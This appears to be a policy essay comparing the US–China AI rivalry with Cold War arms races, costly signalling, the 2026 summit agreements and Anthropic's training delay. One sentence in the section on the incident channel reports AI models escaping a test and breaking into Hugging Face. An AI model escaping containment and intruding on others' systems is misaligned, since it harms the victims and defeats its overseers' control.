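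The agencies disagreed mainly about Soviet aims. Most thought Moscow would need a crash programme to have 400 to 500 missiles ready by mid-1961, and that even this would not bring "decisive military superiority". They saw no sign of such a programme and thought Soviet leaders would not pay for one. The head of Air Force intelligence believed Moscow wanted decisive superiority, so he forecast 880 missiles for 1964. He also rated Soviet missiles more highly than the others did, but his forecast depended heavily on his assumption about motive.

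Budgets also influenced estimates of Soviet missile strength. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Bird and Bird published by the CIA, points out that the highest estimates came from the service that stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. In 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviets to have about 200 ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. When spy planes found no missile bases, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force replied that the missiles were in the areas the planes had not photographed. Only satellites could cover enough of the country to test his claim. The first successful one, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures than all 24 spy flights.

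By then Washington had acted. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the United States started or accelerated after the Soviet successes of 1957. They conclude that the gap was in America's favour by 1961, and probably by 1959. A 1968 CIA paper says the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), a think tank that favours stronger American nuclear forces, James Schlesinger blamed a "Pearl Harbor complex". Schlesinger, a RAND analyst who later became defence secretary, meant that the memory of a surprise attack drove Americans to close gaps that did not exist.

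Khrushchev's boasts are the best Cold War example of a claim of superiority making a rival speed up. He claimed a lead he did not have and helped give the United States a real one. But his words alone would have had much less effect, since Americans believed him largely because Sputnik was passing overhead and Soviet secrecy kept them from checking his other claims.

### The Soviet reaction to the American build-up

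In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in striking first. Khrushchev could not quickly build more ICBMs, but he had hundreds of medium-range missiles, and in 1962 he secretly sent some to Cuba, within range of American cities. Historians still disagree about how much he wanted to repair the nuclear balance and how much he wanted to protect Cuba. If the balance was a large part of his motive, American superiority led him to take a dangerous short cut before the Soviet Union had built a larger arsenal in response.

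By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 ICBM launchers built or under construction, against 1,054 American ones. The increase up to 1964 probably followed plans made before Kennedy took office. American analysts concluded in 1961 that Moscow had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of its clumsy first missiles and wait for a better model. The American build-up and the humiliation in Cuba are more likely to explain the scale of the growth after 1964. But the Soviet Union kept adding ICBMs after the United States stopped in 1967, and continued until it was well ahead.

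People who reject the spiral model often cite the report of Team B, a group of outside critics whom the CIA invited to review its estimates in 1976. In the report, which the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) has reprinted, Team B accused the agency of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. One of its examples was the belief that Soviet weapons were mainly a reaction to American ones. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) makes a similar case against the idea that American restraint would end an arms race.

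In 1995 a Pentagon contractor completed a study based on interviews with former Soviet officials. It found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated Moscow's fear of an American first strike, according to the History News Network. The study appears in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). One general recalled that during a 1972 exercise, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button and wanted to be sure that it was only an exercise.

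Retired Soviet officials have reason to describe their side as defensive, but their recollection of Brezhnev as frightened is not obviously propaganda. Even if he was frightened, he could still have wanted superiority. A government that fears attack may want as many weapons as it can afford, and its rival's restraint would then do little to reduce that number.

### Biological weapons after the 1972 treaty

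The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. But *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) shows that Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. In 1979 an anthrax leak from one of them, in Sverdlovsk, killed at least 66 people.

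Many scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed that the Americans were cheating. Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the KGB told them so in compulsory briefings. The claim was false, but the FBI and the US Army had encouraged it by feeding Moscow false information about American weapons through a double agent. After November 1969, the messages described a secret biological programme that did not exist. The White House and the CIA found out only in 1971, when the messages stopped.

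The deception's effect is uncertain. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that it may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. Leitenberg later concluded from his interviews that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. These views are compatible if the false reports led Moscow to make more anthrax but not to start cheating.

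The Soviet biological weapons programme dated from 1928, when no other country had one, so fear of America cannot explain its origin. Zilinskas attributes its later expansion largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who saw Soviet biology falling far behind the West's and wanted money for genetic engineering. He told the leadership that the Americans would use the new techniques for weapons. He reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but former weapons scientists agreed that Ovchinnikov had won the leadership over.

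American publications probably helped him. In 1970 a US Army journal printed an article about weapons that might harm only certain ethnic groups. The article was one doctor's speculation, but a Soviet military journal would rarely print one like it without official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers would have assumed the American article had such approval. Chinese officials could make the same mistake about an American essay on AI, since the Chinese state also controls publishing.

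Senior Soviet intelligence officers must have known that the American biological weapons programme had ended. The generals wanted a weapon that no enemy knew about or could defend against, and the treaty made surprise more likely. Ambition therefore explains this case better than fear, although the fear of falling behind in biology was real. American restraint did not lead the Soviet Union to hold back, and the treaty had no inspections that might have exposed the cheating or reassured those who sincerely suspected the Americans.

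### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which was meant to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. Soviet leaders feared that a shield would let the United States strike first and then stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. Because SDI threatened the Soviet deterrent, it should have been the American programme most likely to set off an arms spiral.

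Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) from the papers of an official who advised the party leadership on the defence industry. The response was less of an arms spiral than it first appeared. In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large packages of research on missile defence and space weapons, but most of the projects were older than SDI, and the government did not commit to deploying any of them. Design bureaus had relabelled existing work to get money. A space laser called Skif, for example, dated from 1976.

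Soviet scientists had meanwhile advised the government that prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. After the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American shield rather than copy it. The engineers proposed faster-burning rockets, decoys, anti-satellite weapons and a missile with up to ten separate second stages, which would give the defence many more targets. Most of these ideas used proven technology and were fairly cheap. Work on the Skif laser had stopped by September 1987, and that December the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating medium-range missiles, without insisting on limits to SDI.

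The Soviet Union never put its main package of missile countermeasures into service, because the United States never built the shield. Podvig (2013) finds no evidence that the response strained the Soviet economy, which weakens the popular claim that SDI bankrupted Moscow. But he points out that SDI encouraged new missile projects instead of discouraging them. One of these, a gliding warhead that can evade defences, flew in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004. Podvig also thinks a new round of the arms race would have begun if the arms talks had failed.

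One smaller Soviet project was a quick reaction to an American weapon. In November 1984 the United States tested, for the second time, a missile that a fighter aircraft could fire at a satellite. Two weeks later Moscow approved a similar weapon for its own fighters. The Soviet designers simply argued that their country needed what the Americans had, and did not mention SDI.

### When rivals sped up

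| What the frightened side feared | Had it seen a working weapon? | Did it have a cheap answer? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A German bomb (United States) | No | No | Built its own as fast as it could |
| The American bomb (Soviet Union) | Yes | No | Turned a small programme into a huge one |
| Soviet ICBMs (United States) | Yes, in tests | Partly, by keeping bombers in the air | Started or accelerated about a dozen programmes |
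| American genetic engineering (Soviet Union) | No | Yes, its nuclear weapons | Expanded an old programme, largely from ambition |
| SDI (Soviet Union) | No | Yes | Funded research, then planned countermeasures |

The clearest difference between SDI and the first three cases is that the Soviet Union had a cheap way to counter SDI. Rivals also hurried when a working weapon existed, but the Manhattan Project shows that they could hurry without one if scientists already knew the weapon might be possible. The Soviet biological weapons programme does not fit this pattern, because the Soviet Union expanded it despite having nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The programme's supporters used the American threat to get it approved.

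Five famous cases cannot establish a rule, especially since historians write more about races than about governments that stayed calm. The Soviet Union tolerated a large American advantage in long-range bombers through the 1950s and concentrated on weapons that could reach Europe. Schlesinger argued that Soviet planners thought like a land power and did not share American priorities. A rival may therefore tolerate a lead that would terrify the leading country if their positions were reversed.

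China could answer an American lead in AI at low cost with nuclear forces that can survive an attack. As long as Chinese leaders trust those forces, they should react to talk of American dominance more as Moscow reacted to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), with protests, new research money and a search for countermeasures. If they believed an American AI system was tracking their submarines, their reaction would be closer to Stalin's after Hiroshima, when he sped up the Soviet atomic bomb program.

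### How AI differs

Su and Jia warn against comparing AI with nuclear technology at all, and Jeffrey Ding prefers to compare it with electricity. The Cold War cases are less useful for predicting what AI will do than for showing how governments judge a rival, and even for that purpose they differ from the AI competition in three large ways.

Governments ran all the Cold War programmes, but the private companies that lead in AI also compete with one another for customers. A burst of AI activity is therefore weaker evidence of fear than Stalin's special committee was. AI development is also harder to stop. Soviet leaders could quietly abandon the space laser because only its designers would miss it, but a government that halted frontier AI would face opposition from some of its largest companies and their investors.

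AI capability is also much harder to measure than a missile force. American intelligence overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs by a factor of at least 35, even though each one needed a launch site that a camera could see. Satellite photographs ended that uncertainty in 1961, but they can't show how good an AI model is, so Chinese and American officials may both have to live with similar uncertainty about each other's AI.

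The third difference partly makes up for this. Soviet engineers could not buy an American missile and take it apart, but companies sell AI models or give them away, so each country can test much of what the other has made. That makes it harder to bluff as Khrushchev did. But rivals cannot test the models that companies keep to themselves, so they can still assume the worst about them, as Americans could about the areas that LeMay's spy planes had not photographed.

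## Whether reassurance can work between Washington and Beijing

If fear is driving China, good evidence that the United States does not want to dominate it should make it hurry less, but if ambition is driving it, China will accept American concessions and carry on as before. Americans are similarly unsure how to read Chinese restraint. Each government therefore needs gestures that would show the other whether fear or ambition is driving it.

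In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Trustworthy and untrustworthy states both claim to be peaceful, so the claim doesn't help others tell them apart. Game theorists call such claims cheap talk. A *costly signal* is a gesture that a state bent on domination would be reluctant to make.

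### How much a gesture can change

Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that the United States wants only security. A friendly speech by the president leaves that estimate at 50 percent, because a government seeking dominance would give the same speech. If Washington then does something that a security-seeking government would do 80 percent of the time and a dominance-seeking one only 10 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89 percent. That is above the two-thirds threshold beyond which holding back was the better choice in the background section's stag hunt.

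If a more suspicious rival starts from 10 percent, the same gesture raises its estimate only to 47 percent, and a second, equally telling gesture raises it to 88. Kydd's best historical example is also a series of gestures. Mikhail Gorbachev signed the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan, and told the United Nations in December 1988 that he would cut 500,000 troops and pull 5,000 tanks out of Eastern Europe. In 1989 he let the communist governments there fall. Western leaders who had doubted his speeches gradually came to believe him.

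A convincing gesture has to hurt a domineering state more than a security-seeking one, so a large sacrifice is not enough by itself. In the background section's two games, a security-seeking state gets 4 instead of 2 if its rival holds back, a gain of 2. A domineering state gets 5 instead of 2, because it then races alone, a gain of 3. If a gesture reduced either state's payoff by 2.5, only the domineering state, which planned to cheat, would find it worthwhile. Gorbachev's tank cuts met the test because tanks mattered most to a government that might want to invade Western Europe.

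### Five gestures Washington could make

| Gesture | Would a domineering United States make it? | What Beijing could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Yes | Little |
| Promising human control of military decisions | Yes, if nobody can check | Little |
| Opening data centres to inspectors | Probably not | Much, if inspectors could rule out hidden ones |
| Ending chip controls for good | Only if it expected to profit | Much, if profit could not explain it |
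| Dropping the language of dominance | Yes | Very little |

Even a United States that wanted to dominate China would not want Chinese models to help terrorists make a pathogen, so it would share some safety research. Sharing is therefore weak evidence that Washington does not seek dominance, but it is still worthwhile because it could prevent accidents.

Human control of weapons has a longer diplomatic history. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's CISS, recalls that Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should always control nuclear weapons. Sun wants Britain, France and Russia to accept the same principle, and wants experts to discuss extending it to other strategic weapons. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he suggests going through each step of a decision to use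 nuclear weapons and agreeing on red lines. But a commitment to human control is weak evidence of benign American intentions, because even a domineering government would not want a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. A promise not to use AI to hunt Chinese missile submarines would be much stronger evidence, though Beijing could hardly check it.

Washington has already found with chips that a gesture conveys little when it has another explanation. Beijing had no reason to see goodwill in the H20 and H200 sales, because Washington took a share of the revenue and hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. China still wants the controls eased, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) lists this among Xi's main requests in September. Permanently ending the controls would be convincing, because the United States would be giving up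 its greatest advantage and could not take back chips it had already delivered.

It would also do the most harm if China turned out to be expansionist. Jervis's warning about the 1930s applies here, since the concessions most likely to calm a frightened rival are often the ones an aggressive rival most wants. Smaller steps limit the damage but also convey less. Kydd proposes starting with a gesture large enough to be informative but small enough that the side making it can survive if the other exploits it, and making the next one only if the other side responds.

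The United States could drop the language of dominance without giving anything up, so doing so would not prove anything about its aims. It might still help, because Chinese leaders would find it easier to justify accepting an American offer to a domestic audience without boasts like Lutnick's about "addicted" developers.

China would have to pass the same test. It releases models that anyone can download, but an ambitious China would do that too, to win customers. It would be better evidence if China stopped stealing American models and Washington could confirm it, because a country trying to overtake the leader would have the most to lose by stopping.

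### Why arms control fits AI badly

Each side could learn the most from inspection, but it is also the hardest gesture to arrange. Vaynman and Volpe, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI look almost the same and both are spread across a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors could tell the two apart from a distance if they looked different, or could examine military AI closely without seeing much else if it sat in a few isolated places. Because neither is true, they would have to look closely almost everywhere, and would learn industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Nuclear weapons are easier to control because they depend on a few specialised facilities that outsiders can recognise.

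If the two governments agreed to limit the size of training runs, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country had, where they were and what they were computing, and be confident that no others were hidden. Satellite pictures and electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To tell which, inspectors would need access to the software, or chips that kept records their owner could not alter.

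Even good inspections would protect the two sides unequally. The United States has seven to nine times China's compute, so if inspectors missed 10 percent of American chips, the hidden chips would equal 70 to 90 percent of China's total compute. If they missed 10 percent of China's chips, the hidden share would equal less than 2 percent of the American total. China would therefore need much more accurate inspections than the United States to feel equally safe, but Chinese governments have traditionally been wary of intrusive inspections.

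Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable as military rather than limit AI. It could do this with special hardware, watermarks that others can verify or distinct safety protocols, for example. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved products, because they could lose markets by staying out, or because states would help with compliance costs. Rivals could then see more of each other's military AI and would have less reason to suspect every civilian product.

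This might work for drones and ships, which manufacturers can physically mark. It would do less to ease the fear of lasting dominance, which centres on general models in ordinary data centres. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the leading powers will reach major milestones at nearly the same time and that breakthroughs will remain fairly visible, because companies like to publicise them. American companies and their government kept the encryption discoveries of 2026 quiet for months, which counts against the second assumption.

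### The meetings in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, but none of the meetings produced a verifiable limit on AI. Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president since 2017. According to Xiao and colleagues, the two leaders agreed there to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The two governments had already held one in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president.

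The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May described the aim for the whole relationship as "strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". By September, China's version began with a third principle, "respect". Foreign minister Wang Yi said this included respect for each country's social system and path of development, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The White House headed its own September fact sheet "a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship". For party leaders, American acceptance of their rule may be the reassurance that matters most. Americans who want a lead in order to contain authoritarian governments would find it difficult to offer that.

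AI had a larger place in Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Earlier that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The summit produced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

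After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported the phrase as "minimum guardrails". Neither phrase appears in the Chinese accounts. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

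| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |
| Common rules (November) | "Joint guardrails" | AI always under human control |
| Military decisions (November) | Humans must be involved | Not mentioned |

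"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, so the dialogue's American title does not mean that the two governments are discussing machines that far exceed human abilities. In Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump lists "super intelligence" as a field for cooperation, along with farm products and energy, while Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence". The English version omits Trump's remark. The new name could still cause trouble, because an American official who talks about leading in "super intelligence" now seems to be claiming what Chinese leaders might fear most.

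The most important unwritten item is the understanding on military AI. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Both sides might have reached a real understanding and wanted to keep it informal, or Bessent might have exaggerated a general remark about human control. Without a text, neither government can accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

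The text on the incident channel doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Some have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

The channel could still be useful between governments that do not trust each other. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, warns that one country may mistake another's technical failure for an attack. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American company. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have had to decide within hours whether the intrusion was deliberate. A call from Washington would help only if it included details that China could check, since a real attacker would also call it an accident. Prompt reports of embarrassing failures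 would be among the few signals the channel allows that are credible because they hurt the sender.

### Talks in the middle of a race

American officials continued to compete in public throughout. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote of "super intelligence" that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Hours later Xi, standing beside Trump, spoke of the two countries' responsibility to keep AI under human control.

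The governments also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios welcomed it but wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The same day, a Chinese spokesman said China was willing to continue the talks but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October Wang Yi went further and proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts...*, 2026). Trump rejected global rules again at the Shenzhen meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, on the day he met Xi.

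Beijing kept meeting with Washington even after the US tightened its chip controls three days before Shenzhen. This is some evidence against the crudest version of the spiral claim, that American talk of dominance simply makes China more hostile, since a more hostile Beijing should have become less willing to meet. The more careful version is that such talk leads China to spend more, keep more secret and accept more risk, and a government can do all three while its diplomats keep meeting. A frightened China would want talks to learn what Washington was planning, but an ambitious one would want them too. Analysts at the think tank CSIS thought in May that Beijing was trying to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls (*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, 2026).

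The talks reveal little about motives, because neither side has yet given up anything on AI that it would miss. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough in September, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), a sceptical conservative assessment of the May meeting, expects future talks to include "testing commitments". Such testing makes sense for both governments, but the AI agreements contain hardly any commitments so far.

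An offer to talk can also look like weakness. Asia Times (2026) reports that after news of the planned dialogue came out in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing its lead. The Chinese respondents in Kertzer, Brutger and Quek's survey reacted similarly to an American retreat. Washington would therefore do better to make a concession when it is plainly not under pressure, and to say what it expects in return.

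### Anthropic's six-week delay

A company can also hold back on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI do what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

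Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the length of the delay. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments, and its competitors have not stopped. Two or three days would barely reduce an American lead over China of four to nine months.

The delay does not pass Kydd's test as a signal to Beijing, even if it is expensive for Anthropic. A company that wanted the United States to dominate China would also spend six weeks protecting its models from Chinese spies. Beijing can't easily see whether a training run has started, and the decision does not bind Anthropic's competitors or the US government. Chinese officials also know that Amodei wants tight chip controls, which would preserve the American lead while American companies slowed down. They could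 reasonably see the delay as a precaution by a confident leader.

Beijing had already doubted the value of such slowdowns when American executives called for them in September, and the *Qiushi* essay also treats the danger as one for all countries to manage together. Mueller, writing in the same RAND collection as Vaynman and Volpe, adds that restraint may not change a rival's opinion very much, because reputations change slowly.

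The delay is more likely to influence other American companies than China, because they can better judge what a company gives up by delaying. To influence China, Anthropic or Washington would have to offer a longer pause that outsiders could verify, on the condition that Chinese developers made a similar one. Amodei suggested part of such a process to the UN Security Council in September. Governments would start with agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify one another's promises.

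### Bargaining from a large lead

Anthropic believes that talks go best when the United States is far ahead, because China then has more reason to accept American terms. The commitment problem suggests the opposite, since a country far ahead has less reason to keep its promises. Both effects can operate at once. As the American lead grows, China does worse without a deal but also has less reason to trust one.

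| American lead | China's result without a deal | Chance that Washington keeps its word | Value of the deal to China | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 35 | 90% | 36.5 | Accept |
| Large | 25 | 50% | 22.5 | Refuse |
| Overwhelming | 5 | 20% | 12 | Accept |

With these invented numbers, talks succeed at both ends of the table and fail in the middle. Anthropic's argument is right about the last row, although the outcome there is closer to surrender than to reassurance. That situation may never occur. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will continue to protect China, its result without a deal will stay well above 5, and a growing American lead would make agreement steadily harder.

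The United States once negotiated from an overwhelming lead. In 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and the plan failed. Stalin may never have intended to accept inspections, but the American offer required him to stop his programme while the United States kept its weapons. Aschenbrenner proposes a similar arrangement for AI.

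The 1987 missile treaty better supports the case for bargaining from strength. The United States began putting its own medium-range missiles in Western Europe in 1983, and four years later Moscow agreed to eliminate the whole class. But Washington gave up its missiles too, inspectors could count what both sides destroyed, and neither country had the other at its mercy. An AI agreement has the best chance under similar conditions, with each side holding something the other wants it to give up. With an American lead of four to nine months, China still has its own frontier laboratories and models to bargain with. If the United States gained the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants, Beijing might value an American promise less and have more reason to keep racing than to sign.
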